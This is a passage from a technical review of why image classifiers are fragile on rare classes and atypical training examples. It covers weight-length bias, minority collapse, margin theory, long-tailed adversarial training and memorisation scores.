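| 100 to 1 | 50 | 98.1% | 9.7% |

The five classes that became rare were the easier ones when every class had the same number of training examples, so their difficulty can't explain the result. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the network's error on them was above the 90% expected from guessing at random among ten classes. The effect was smaller on simpler images. At the same ratio, the rare-class error was 6.2% for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 28.6% for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

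Because the total number of images stayed fixed, the rare classes in this experiment shrank both in absolute size and relative to the others. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, separated the two effects by keeping each rare class at five images for CIFAR-10, or six for Fashion-MNIST, and enlarging only the common classes. When the common classes reached 1,000 times the size of the rare ones, test performance on the rare classes got worse. Adding examples of other classes can therefore harm a class, at least if it has only a handful of images.

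### Longer weights for common classes

One explanation concerns the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers h, its features, and the last layer has one weight vector w for each class. The score, or logit, of a class is the dot product w·h, so the boundary between classes a and b is the flat surface in feature space where w_a·h = w_b·h.

If the two weight vectors have the same length, the boundary runs halfway between their directions. If one is longer, the boundary moves towards the shorter one. For example, if the vectors are at right angles, with lengths 2 for the common class and 1 for the rare one, the boundary lies 63 degrees from the common direction and 27 degrees from the rare one. The network therefore assigns an image whose features point midway between the two to the common class. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained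 ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a widely observed reason why accuracy drops on rare classes: frequent classes tend to get longer weights, which leaves less of the feature space to the others.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived how much longer the weights should be. They used a simplified model, the unconstrained features model, which keeps the last layer but replaces all earlier layers with features that training can choose freely for each example. The assumption behind it is that a large network can produce nearly any features it needs. For k classes, half of them common and half rare, the solution with the largest margin has

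‖w_common‖² / ‖w_rare‖² = [(1 − 2/k)·√R + s] / [(1 − 2/k) + s], where s = √((R + 1)/2) / k

With ten classes, the weight vectors of the common classes are 1.6 times as long as those of the rare classes when the class imbalance is 10 to 1, and 2.4 times as long when it is 100 to 1.

But in the same solution, the feature vectors of the rare classes are longer than those of the common classes, by a factor of 1.7 at 10 to 1 and 2.9 at 100 to 1. The two differences cancel in the logits, so every training example has the same logit margin whatever the size of its class. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, a rare training example at 100 to 1 is about 31% farther from its nearest boundary in feature space than a common one, but about 55% closer when each distance is divided by the length of the example's feature vector.

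The relevance of these comparisons depends on how much the features of new images vary. Rare classes are fragile if the variation is proportional to the length of the features, but they are no worse off than other classes if it is the same in every class. Unequal weight lengths alone are therefore weak evidence of fragility.

The theory's prediction about the compensating features is also less certain than its prediction about the weights. In the trained networks, the weights came close to the predicted pattern at all ratios, but the features matched it poorly at 100 to 1, mainly those of the rare classes. If real networks do not lengthen the features of rare classes as much as the model predicts, those features do not fully offset the longer weights of the common classes.

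### When the weights of rare classes draw together

The directions of the weight vectors change too. For classes of equal size, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in 2020 that they named neural collapse. When training continues long after the training error reaches zero, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. These points, and the weight vectors that line up with them, spread out as evenly as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is −1/(K − 1), so the vectors for ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

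Fang and colleagues asked what unequal class sizes do to this pattern. Their layer-peeled model also treats the features as free choices, but limits how long weights and features can be:

minimise over W and H: average loss over all N examples

subject to: mean of ‖w_k‖² over classes ≤ E_W, and mean of ‖h‖² within each class, averaged over classes, ≤ E_H

Here W holds the weight vectors, H holds the features, and E_W and E_H are fixed limits. Because the loss is an average over examples, the common classes account for nearly all of it when R is large. Separating these classes lowers the loss more than separating the rare ones, so the optimal weights of the common classes move apart and those of the rare classes move together.

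When Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically, the angle between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank as R grew and reached zero at a finite ratio. They named this minority collapse. All rare classes then have the same weight vector, and therefore the same logit for every input, so the network can't tell them apart. Fang and colleagues proved only the weaker result that the weight vectors become identical in the limit as R goes to infinity. Hong and Ling later derived the exact finite threshold, and Dang and colleagues derived one for networks whose features cannot be negative, as is the case after the common ReLU operation.

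Fang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks by training VGG and ResNet models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with three, five or seven of the ten classes common. The angles between the rare classes' weight vectors fell to zero when the ratio was high enough, and this happened at a lower ratio when more of the classes were common. The vectors also had almost exactly the same length.

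Thrampoulidis and colleagues dispute how relevant this is to ordinary training. A network with fully merged rare classes can't classify its rare training examples, so minority collapse can't occur in a network with zero training error. For training without any penalty on the length of the weights, they prove that the cosine of the angle between two rare classes is

(R − 7) / (R − 7 + 2k·(2 + √((R + 1)/2)))

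again with half of the classes rare. This stays below 1 for every finite R. For ten classes it gives:

| Common to rare | Angle between two rare classes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 96° |
| 10 to 1 | 88° |
| 100 to 1 | 70° |
| 1,000 to 1 | 48° |

Most training does include such a penalty, known as weight decay, and the disagreement is largely about its strength. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that a weak enough penalty also prevents collapse at any given finite imbalance ratio. They read Fang and colleagues' experiments as showing collapse at around 100 to 1 with a weight decay of 0.005, but only above 1,000 to 1 with the more usual 0.0005. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and complete collapse seems to occur under extreme imbalance or heavy weight decay.

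Collapse also isn't needed to explain poor results on rare classes. The network with a 98.1% error on its rare classes had fitted all of their training images, so the weight vectors of those classes cannot have merged. A partial narrowing of the angles between these vectors could still contribute, but it mainly brings rare classes closer to each other, so it doesn't explain why a network would misclassify rare-class images as common classes.

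Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, avoid the distortion by averaging the loss within each class first and then across classes. This is equivalent to weighting each example by one over the size of its class. They prove that the minimum of this loss has the fully symmetric pattern of neural collapse, with equal angles between all classes, however unequal the class sizes are. They also cover classes with no training examples, the extreme case of Fang and colleagues' limit. The weight vectors of these classes coincide with each other and are at right angles to those of the known classes.

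The proof fixes the length of every weight and feature vector at 1, which excludes the weight-length effect by assumption. It also describes only the training examples at the minimum of the loss. A class with 50 images can have perfectly placed training features even if the features of new images from that class are in different positions.

### Why margins on training examples mislead

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse this gap between training examples and new ones in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They study a linear classifier, which can represent the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed.

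Their model extends the two bell curves to d dimensions. An input is μ plus noise for the rare class and −μ plus noise for the common class, where μ is a vector and the noise is independent in each dimension with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is a support vector machine, which chooses the flat boundary with the largest distance κ to the nearest training example. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression ends up with a boundary in the same direction after long enough training.

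The theorem describes what happens when the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d both grow while their ratio stays fixed. If n/d is below a critical value, a flat boundary almost certainly separates all training examples without error. The margin of a new input is then

rare class: ρ‖μ‖ + β + G

common class: ρ‖μ‖ − β + G

where G is a random number from a standard bell curve, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true direction μ, and β is the constant term of the classifier, which is negative. For a training input, the margin is instead the larger of κ and the same expression. Training thus lifts every margin that would have been below κ up to exactly κ, and leaves the others as they were.

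This is possible in high dimensions because the noise in each example points in its own direction, almost at right angles to the noise in the others. Tilting the weight vector slightly towards an example's noise raises that example's margin but does not improve the classification of new inputs. The total increase in margin, summed over all examples, is limited, and the limit is tighter when there are more examples per dimension. Because a rare class has few examples, raising the margins of a given share of them uses little of this total. The largest overall margin therefore comes from a boundary that lies close to the rare class and fits the noise in many of its examples.

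Lyu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation of 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, where ‖μ‖ is 1.75 and 15% of examples belong to the rare class. Solving the theorem's equations for these settings gives approximately:

| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin, training examples | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| Mean margin, new inputs | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Share of training examples lifted to κ (0.94) | 61% | 18% |
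| Error on new inputs | 25% | 3% |
| Mean boundary distance, correctly classified new inputs | 1.10 | 1.93 |

Training margins are larger than the margins on new inputs by 0.55 for the rare class and by 0.10 for the common one. The weight vector has length 1, so these margins are also distances to the boundary (negative for inputs on the wrong side), and the rare class in this model is therefore fragile in the strict sense.

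The equations also separate the error caused by unequal numbers of examples from the error caused by having too little data for so many dimensions. Moving the boundary to the midpoint between the classes, without changing its direction, would give both classes an error of about 10%. If the direction were also exactly right, both errors would fall to 4%. Most of the rare class's excess error therefore comes from the boundary's position, as in the one-dimensional example, even though the classifier makes no training errors.

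Developers can correct the boundary's position through margin rebalancing, which means requiring a larger margin for the rare class than for the common one. Lyu and colleagues prove that in their setting this changes only the constant term. The best ratio of the rare class's margin to the common class's is roughly the square root of 1/π, where π is the rare class's share of the data. With a 15% share, that suggests a margin about 2.6 times as large.

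Moving the boundary has limits, which a further theorem describes for extreme imbalance. Let m be the number of rare examples and s the squared length of μ. As the number of dimensions grows, there are three cases:

- If d/m is well below s, the ordinary classifier gets nearly all inputs of both classes right.
- If d/m lies between s and s², the ordinary classifier gets nearly all rare inputs wrong, but margin rebalancing brings the errors of both classes close to zero.
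- If d/m is well above s², no position of the boundary does better than guessing.

In the last case the rare class has too few examples to reveal the right direction, and only more data or better features would help.

Lyu and colleagues checked the predicted shape of the training margins on 953 immune cells described by the activity of 2,000 genes (20% in the rare class), 555 CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer (10%), and 6,377 film reviews (2%). For the images and reviews, they took the features from pre-trained networks and trained only a new last layer. In all three datasets, the training margins looked like bell curves cut off at a minimum value, and the cut-off affected the rare class more, which also had worse test accuracy.

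These checks support the mechanism, but they don't cover all of deep learning. A network that trains all its layers also changes the features, which the theorem treats as fixed. The theorem also assumes two classes with equal spread in every direction, but classes with unequal spread can differ in robustness even when they have the same number of training examples. Lyu and colleagues offer conjectures and some experiments for more than two classes and for unequal spread.

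### Features and pixels

None of these studies measures how far a real photograph lies from the boundary in pixels. Fang and colleagues and Thrampoulidis and colleagues measure angles and lengths in the last layer, and test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues measure exact distances in their simulated data, where the linear classifier receives the inputs directly, but for the dog and deer images they measure distances between lists of features.

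A distance in features doesn't translate directly into a distance in pixels because, as with logit margins, it also depends on how quickly the features change as the input changes. They might change faster or more slowly around inputs from a class with few training examples than around other inputs, and last-layer measurements don't show which.

Low accuracy on a class with few training examples doesn't show that the boundary is closer to that class either, because accuracy doesn't measure how far correctly classified inputs are from the boundary. Tests with adversarial attacks come closer to measuring this distance, and most such tests on classes with unequal numbers of examples concern adversarial training.

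### Adversarial training makes the shift larger

In the one-dimensional example, suppose that an attacker can move every value by up to 0.5 towards the other class. The rare class then effectively sits at 0.5 and the common class at −0.5. Choosing the threshold to minimise average robust error is the same as choosing it for these closer curves. For a budget ε the result is

t = ln(R) / (2·(1 − ε))

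With equal numbers the threshold stays at 0. At 10 to 1 it moves from 1.15 to 2.30, and the outcome for the rare class is worse by every measure:

| Threshold chosen for | Clean error, rare class | Robust error, rare class | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs (1.15) | 56% | 74% | 11.2% |
| Attacked inputs (2.30) | 90% | 96% | 9.0% |

Adversarial training can leave the rare class less robust than ordinary training does. The attack makes the two classes harder to tell apart, so the classifier relies more on how common each class is. On average, the resulting classifier is barely better than one that always predicts the common class, which would have a robust error of 9.1%.

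Deep networks can form more flexible boundaries than a single threshold, but tests on long-tailed data show a similar imbalance. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest and the others fall in between. They counted how many test images a network still classified correctly when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

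Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with several methods designed for unequal classes. RoBal, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the logits during adversarial training to counter the advantage of large classes. TAET, from 2025, starts with ordinary training on unaltered images and then switches to attacked ones, with a loss meant to even out the classes. RobustLT, from 2026, gives the attacker a larger budget for small classes and a smaller one for large classes during training. In the one-dimensional example, changing the budgets from 0.5 for both classes to 0.8 for the rare class and 0.2 for the common one moves the threshold back towards the common class, from 2.30 to 2.00. Zhao and colleagues' own method, CGRm, builds on RobustLT's budgets.

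Zhao and colleagues report averages for all ten classes and for the eight smallest, from which the figures for the two largest follow. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy to show what share of correctly classified images withstood the attack. All results are for a ResNet:

| Method | Clean accuracy, two largest classes | Clean accuracy, other eight | Robust accuracy, two largest | Robust accuracy, other eight | Correct images that withstood the attack, other eight |
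|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 97% | 46% | 79% | 13% | 29% |
| RoBal | 90% | 68% | 61% | 27% | 39% |
| TAET | 88% | 60% | 62% | 26% | 44% |
| RobustLT | 96% | 47% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| CGRm | 86% | 68% | 65% | 28% | 41% |

With ordinary adversarial training, 81% of correctly classified images in the two largest classes withstood the attack, compared with 29% in the other classes. The smaller classes' low robust accuracy therefore reflects fragility and not just low clean accuracy. This is the most direct evidence here about distance in input space, although a test at one attack budget measures only how many images lie within that budget's distance of the boundary.

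The methods also rank differently in the last column. On the smaller classes, CGRm has a much higher robust accuracy than RobustLT (28% against 19%), but nearly the same share of its correctly classified images withstands the attack. Most of its advantage comes from classifying more images correctly before the attack. TAET has the highest share that withstands the attack, though not the highest robust accuracy.

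### Which pairs of classes fail

Most methods treat all errors on a weak class alike, but Zhao and colleagues argue that it also matters which class the attacked images are mistaken for. In their tests, attacked images from small classes were often misclassified as large ones, which is what a shifted threshold would cause.

CGRm uses this information during training. Every ten epochs it attacks a part of the training set and counts how often images of class i end up in class j. It then gives each pair of classes a score:

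score(i, j) = share of class i mistaken for j × √(size of j / size of the largest class) × 1 / (distance between the two classes' average features)

For each class, the method keeps the three highest-scoring rivals and adds a penalty whenever an attacked image's logit for the correct class does not exceed a rival's logit by a set margin. It also gives weak classes more weight in the loss and, during training, adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's logit. This last step is a multi-class version of undoing the ln(R)/2 shift.

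The score isn't evidence that large classes receive the errors, because it gives those classes more weight by design. If the smallest and largest classes received equally many errors at the same feature distance, the smallest class's score would be only 0.14 times the largest's.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Without the correction for class shares, robust accuracy on the eight smaller classes fell from 27.1% to 20.5% and clean accuracy from 62.4% to 45.6%. Without the penalty on selected pairs, robust accuracy fell only to 24.6%. The correction therefore contributed more than the penalty, which suggests that much of the failure comes from the same shift as in the one-dimensional example.

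Adding the pair penalty raised robust accuracy on the eight smaller classes by about 2.5 points on average, but lowered it on the two largest by about 12 points each. The average over all classes fell slightly. This is consistent with the penalty moving the boundaries between large and small classes rather than making more room for both.

CGRm, the newer method, helps less when the imbalance is milder. On a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 to 1, ordinary adversarial training with CGRm reached a robust accuracy of 18.2% on the smaller classes, compared with 18.1% for RoBal, which is five years older. Adding CGRm to a stronger training method that also perturbs the network's weights raised robust accuracy on those classes from 19.5% to 23.9%.

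The large and small classes also differ in what they depict, which further weakens the comparison between them. Researchers usually build this version of CIFAR-10 by shrinking the classes in their standard order, which makes "airplane" and "automobile" the two largest. "Automobile" was also the highest-scoring class in most of the CIFAR-10 models that Shah and colleagues measured, so part of the gap between 81% and 29% could have existed even if every class had the same number of training examples. Repeating the training with the class sizes reversed would show how much of the gap is due to size rather than to the classes themselves.

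## Do atypical examples lie closer to the boundary, and what does fitting them do to it?

Classes with equal numbers of training images can still differ in how varied those images are. The class "bird" might have hundreds of photographs of sparrows on branches and only one of an ostrich seen from behind. An atypical example, such as the ostrich photograph, is unlike most others in its class, and a network usually classifies it correctly only after training on it. Rare kinds of image within a class could therefore cause fragility even when all classes are the same size.

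### Memorisation scores

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a precise measure of how far a network depends on having seen an example. The memorisation score is the chance that a network gets the example right after training on the full dataset, minus the chance after training on the same dataset without it:

mem(x) = P(correct, trained with x) − P(correct, trained without x)

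The chances are taken over repeated training runs with different random starts. Suppose 100 networks are trained with the ostrich photograph and 100 without it. If 98 of the networks trained with it classify it as a bird, but only 12 of the others do, the photograph's score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. For a sparrow photograph the counts might be 100 and 97, which gives 0.03, because a network can learn to label it correctly from other sparrow photographs. Memorisation here refers only to the label, and the network need not store the picture.

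Applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) needed far fewer because it trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every network could help estimate every example's score. Of its 2,000 ImageNet networks, about 1,400 were trained on any given image and about 600 were not. By the paper's error bound, a score is typically off by no more than about 0.05. These scores are probably somewhat higher than those for the full dataset, because a 70% sample can leave out some of an image's few look-alikes.

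### Why memorising can be necessary

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label of such an example, a classifier can fit the example only by memorising its label.

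Whether memorising an atypical example helps on new inputs depends on how rare its subpopulation is. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all inputs will probably appear again, and memorising its one example can make the classifier correct on the whole subpopulation. Memorising an example of a kind that almost never recurs brings no such benefit. A single example looks the same in both cases, so getting the benefit requires memorising the useless examples too.

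Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the classifier gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that it appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations seen once. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ is 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to a best possible error of 15%.

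The argument also implies that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for rare subgroups than for common ones. Differentially private training, which prevents a network from depending much on any single example, lowers accuracy. Feldman cites drops from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. However, private training also adds random noise, which can itself cause errors.

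The theorem assumes that the label of a rare subpopulation cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. It is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to inputs that combine several rare features.

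### Tests on real images

Feldman and Zhang looked for these effects in MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore only slightly more useful than random ones.

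The theory also predicts that a single training image can determine whether a network classifies a particular test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang similarly defined the influence of a training image on a test image as the chance of getting the test image right when the network is trained with the training image, minus the chance when it is trained without it. They counted pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had that much influence. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, although it determines the outcome for only a small part of the test set.

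To save time, they also tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its features, and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. Scores computed this way completely failed to detect the memorised images, so most of the memorisation seems to happen in the earlier layers. Theories of the last layer treat those earlier layers as fixed or freely adjustable.

### What fitting a lone example does to the boundary

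None of this says how far an atypical example lies from the boundary, but geometry sets a limit. Suppose a network correctly labels an atypical example x and also an example z of another class, at a distance r from x. The prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. If it changes at a distance s from x, then x is at most s from the boundary and z is at most r − s from it, so

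d(x) + d(z) ≤ r

Any classifier that fits two examples of opposite classes must have a boundary between them. Suppose a typical example z lies 3 units from a smooth boundary, and the training data include a lone example of the opposite class 1 unit from z, well inside the region assigned to z's class. Once the network fits both, z is at most 1 unit from the boundary, and at least one of the two examples is within 0.5 units of it, so fitting the lone example has made z fragile.

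In two or three dimensions, the boundary can fit a lone example in the middle of another class only by enclosing it in a small pocket. In thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can often fit the example by tilting slightly towards the noise specific to that example, as in Lyu and colleagues' theory of training margins. The limit on the two distances applies in both cases.

The limit matters only when r is small. A photograph can be unlike the rest of its class without resembling any other class, and then it may have no close neighbours. Atypical examples should therefore lie near the boundary when they look like members of another class, but not necessarily otherwise.

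New images of a rare kind lie closer to the boundary than the training image does. Suppose the pocket is a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions, with the training image at its centre. The training image is then ρ from the boundary, but a point chosen uniformly at random inside the ball is on average only ρ/(d + 1) from it. That is 9% of the radius in ten dimensions and 0.03% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image. Real pockets aren't balls, and real images don't fill them evenly, but the calculation shows how a network could label a new ostrich correctly and still leave it very close to the boundary.

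A direct test would sort images by memorisation score and estimate each one's distance to the decision boundary, for example with DeepFool, in a network trained without adversarial examples. The main experiments on atypical examples instead use adversarial training and measure how many images withstand an attack of a fixed size.

Folds around training examples are also unlikely to account for all of the nearby boundary. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the altered images also changed the average output of four networks that differed from it only in their random starts. When the attack was small, a sizeable share of the successful changes hardly affected that average. All five networks learned from the same images, so many of the folds those images cause should recur in all of them. The changes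 that hardly affected the other four seem to depend on accidents of one training run. Crawford and colleagues did not compare typical with atypical images, so the share of such changes could differ between them.

### Atypical examples in adversarial training

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used memorisation scores to divide CIFAR-100 into typical and atypical images in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, a separate paper from their work on errors by class. They counted a training image as atypical if its score was above 0.15, as about 40% were, and as typical if its score was below 0.02. A test image was atypical if at least one atypical training image had an influence of more than 0.15 on it. It was typical if no atypical training image had an influence above 0.02 on it and ordinary networks classified it correctly at least 80% of the time.

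They then ran adversarial training for 200 epochs, with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. By the end, both networks, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet, classified nearly all of the clean atypical training images correctly. On attacked copies of these images, the ResNet-18 reached about 80% accuracy and the WideResNet about 100%. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose to nearly 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% from the early epochs onward.

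The WideResNet's result is evidence against the simplest version of the folding argument. Nearly every atypical training image withstood the attack, which suggests that the boundary is farther from nearly all of them than the attack's budget, though a stronger attack might find it closer. Other classes did not crowd these images so tightly that the network had to put the boundary within that distance, and the weakness appeared in new images instead.

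Results for typical and atypical test images allow a closer comparison. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack:

| Dataset and stage of adversarial training | Test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images that withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, most robust stage | Typical | 90.6% | 59.0% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust stage | Atypical | 29.5% | 7.7% | 26% |
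| CIFAR-100, most accurate stage | Typical | 88.3% | 51.0% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100, most accurate stage | Atypical | 40.1% | 8.3% | 21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, most robust stage | Typical | 97.5% | 85.3% | 87% |
| Tiny ImageNet, most robust stage | Atypical | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23% |

The CIFAR-100 rows show results for the ResNet-18. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures from ImageNet, the researchers used 50 classes, a ResNet-32 and half the attack budget.

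Even among images the network classifies correctly, the attack succeeds much more often on atypical ones, so they are fragile in the strict sense. But the way Xu and colleagues chose the groups exaggerates the contrast. They required typical test images to be easy for ordinary networks, selected atypical ones because a single training image could change the prediction, and left out the images in between.

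Xu and colleagues attribute the low robust accuracy to a lack of data. Earlier theory suggests that learning to withstand attacks takes many more examples than learning to classify clean inputs, and a rare subpopulation has only one or a few.

### The effect on typical examples

Fitting atypical images also made networks less robust on typical ones. Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical images together with none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. With none, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52% on typical test images. With all of them, these fell to 85% and 44%, despite the extra training data. In ordinary training, adding the atypical images did not reduce clean accuracy on typical ones and slightly improved it on CIFAR-100.

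They attribute the damage to atypical images that resemble another class. For example, one picture labelled "plate" looks much like an apple. A network that learns to classify such pictures as plates, even after an attack has altered them, has trouble distinguishing real apples from plates. This fits the limit on distances, because adversarial training has to push the boundary away from the odd plate, towards the apples.

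To support the explanation, Xu and colleagues report that the average "cosine distance" between the features of typical images from different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the atypical images. They conclude from this that the classes had become more mixed. But the formula they print is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and a lower cosine means the vectors point in more different directions. Their conclusion follows only if they subtracted the cosine from 1 and left that out of the formula.

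Their remedy gives less weight to atypical images that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class, and adds a penalty that keeps the features of different classes apart. On CIFAR-100, it raised overall clean accuracy from 56.9% to 59.5%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 27.4% to 27.3%. Atypical images remained fragile, with robust accuracy going from 7.7% to 8.7% in one version of the remedy and to 7.4% in another.

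### Hard examples in a 2026 study

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, sorted images by difficulty, measured by how often a network got them wrong in the course of training. This takes far less computation than a memorisation score. They removed either the easiest or the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ran adversarial training on the rest:

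| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

The hard images improved accuracy on clean inputs but reduced it under attack, by an amount that depended on the size of the attack. In a separate test, removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at an attack budget of 8 levels per pixel value and by 0.7 at 4 levels, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2 levels. This pattern would make sense if the harm comes from the space that adversarial training has to clear around each hard image, since a smaller budget requires less space.

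The researchers also tested whether networks learn anything general from these images. Under attack, networks classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images correctly if they had trained on them, and 0% if they had not, so these images in effect had a memorisation score near 1. On easy images, networks had substantial robust accuracy even without having trained on them.

Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 images, either the easiest or the hardest. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 78.5% for the easiest images and 77.6% for the hardest. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 39.6% for the easiest images but 8.7% for the hardest, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. Hard images therefore contain enough information for ordinary classification, but apparently in patterns that a small attack can reverse.

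Lee and colleagues' theory of why hard images harm the others is less convincing than these experiments. In their model, a linear classifier learns from normal examples, which have a robust feature that the attack is too small to reverse, and hard examples, which instead have a memorisation feature that is reliable only during training. They prove that accuracy on normal examples falls as the number of hard ones grows, but only for a classifier whose constant term is not zero. The effect disappears when the constant is zero, and the model gives no reason for it to be anything else, because it treats the two classes symmetrically. Even with a constant of 0.5, and attacked normal examples whose robust feature averages one standard deviation, raising the share of hard examples from zero to 20% lowers robust accuracy only from 81.2% to 81.1%.

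Another theorem by Lee and colleagues shows that an attack raises the training signal from hard examples more than from easy ones. They define hard examples in the theorem as those closer to the boundary, but in the experiments as those the network often gets wrong. They did not measure whether these images also lie closer to the boundary once the network has fitted them.

Removing hard images also discards useful information, so the researchers proposed softening their labels instead. Normally, a network learns to give the correct class a probability of 1. Their method lowers this target for harder images, for example to 0.5 for the hardest, and divides the remainder among the other classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0% and hardly changed clean accuracy. Softening all labels equally, by the same average amount, gave only 52.0%, which suggests that the gain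 depends on targeting the hard images.

### Rare groups that lack a usual feature

Some groups within a class are rare because they lack a feature that most examples of the class have. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a network can learn to rely partly on the background and do badly on waterbirds photographed on land.

Such a group can be fragile without any memorisation. Suppose a linear classifier uses two features, the bird and the background, each equal to +1 if it suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird. With weights of 2 for the bird and 1 for the background, a waterbird on water scores 3 and a waterbird on land scores 1. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √5, gives distances to the boundary of 1.34 and 0.45. The classifier makes no mistakes, but waterbirds on land are only a third as far from the boundary as waterbirds on water.

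If the weights are swapped, a waterbird on land scores −1 and gets the wrong label. A large network can still fit the few training photographs of this kind by memorising details peculiar to each, but a new photograph lacks those details. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found, in simulations and on two image datasets, that making a network much larger than it needs to be to fit its training data can raise the error on minority groups while lowering the average error.

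They argue that this happens because training favours solutions that require memorising fewer examples. Suppose the background is misleading in 50 of 1,000 training photographs, while the bird is too blurred to recognise in 100. A network large enough to memorise either set will tend to rely on the background, because it then has to memorise 50 photographs instead of 100.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), however, found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger networks did no worse on the worst-off group, and sometimes did better, under ordinary training with no information about groups. Sagawa and colleagues had given minority examples extra weight during training, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. Both papers report errors rather than distances to the boundary, so the difference in boundary distance remains a prediction.

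### Mislabelled examples

A picture of a dog labelled "cat" also gets a high memorisation score, because networks that haven't trained on it classify it as a dog. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that statistics cannot separate low-quality or mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare subpopulations. Feldman and Zhang likewise found atypical, mislabelled and unrecognisable pictures among the high-scoring images.

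Mislabelled and atypical images should affect the boundary differently. A mislabelled dog sits among ordinary dogs, so fitting it brings the boundary close to many typical images. Feldman's argument for memorisation does not apply to it, because the other dogs reveal the correct label. An atypical image, such as the ostrich, may have no near neighbours, in which case fitting it would not bring the boundary closer to other images. If many of the images treated as atypical are mislabelled, experiments will overestimate the damage that real atypical images do.

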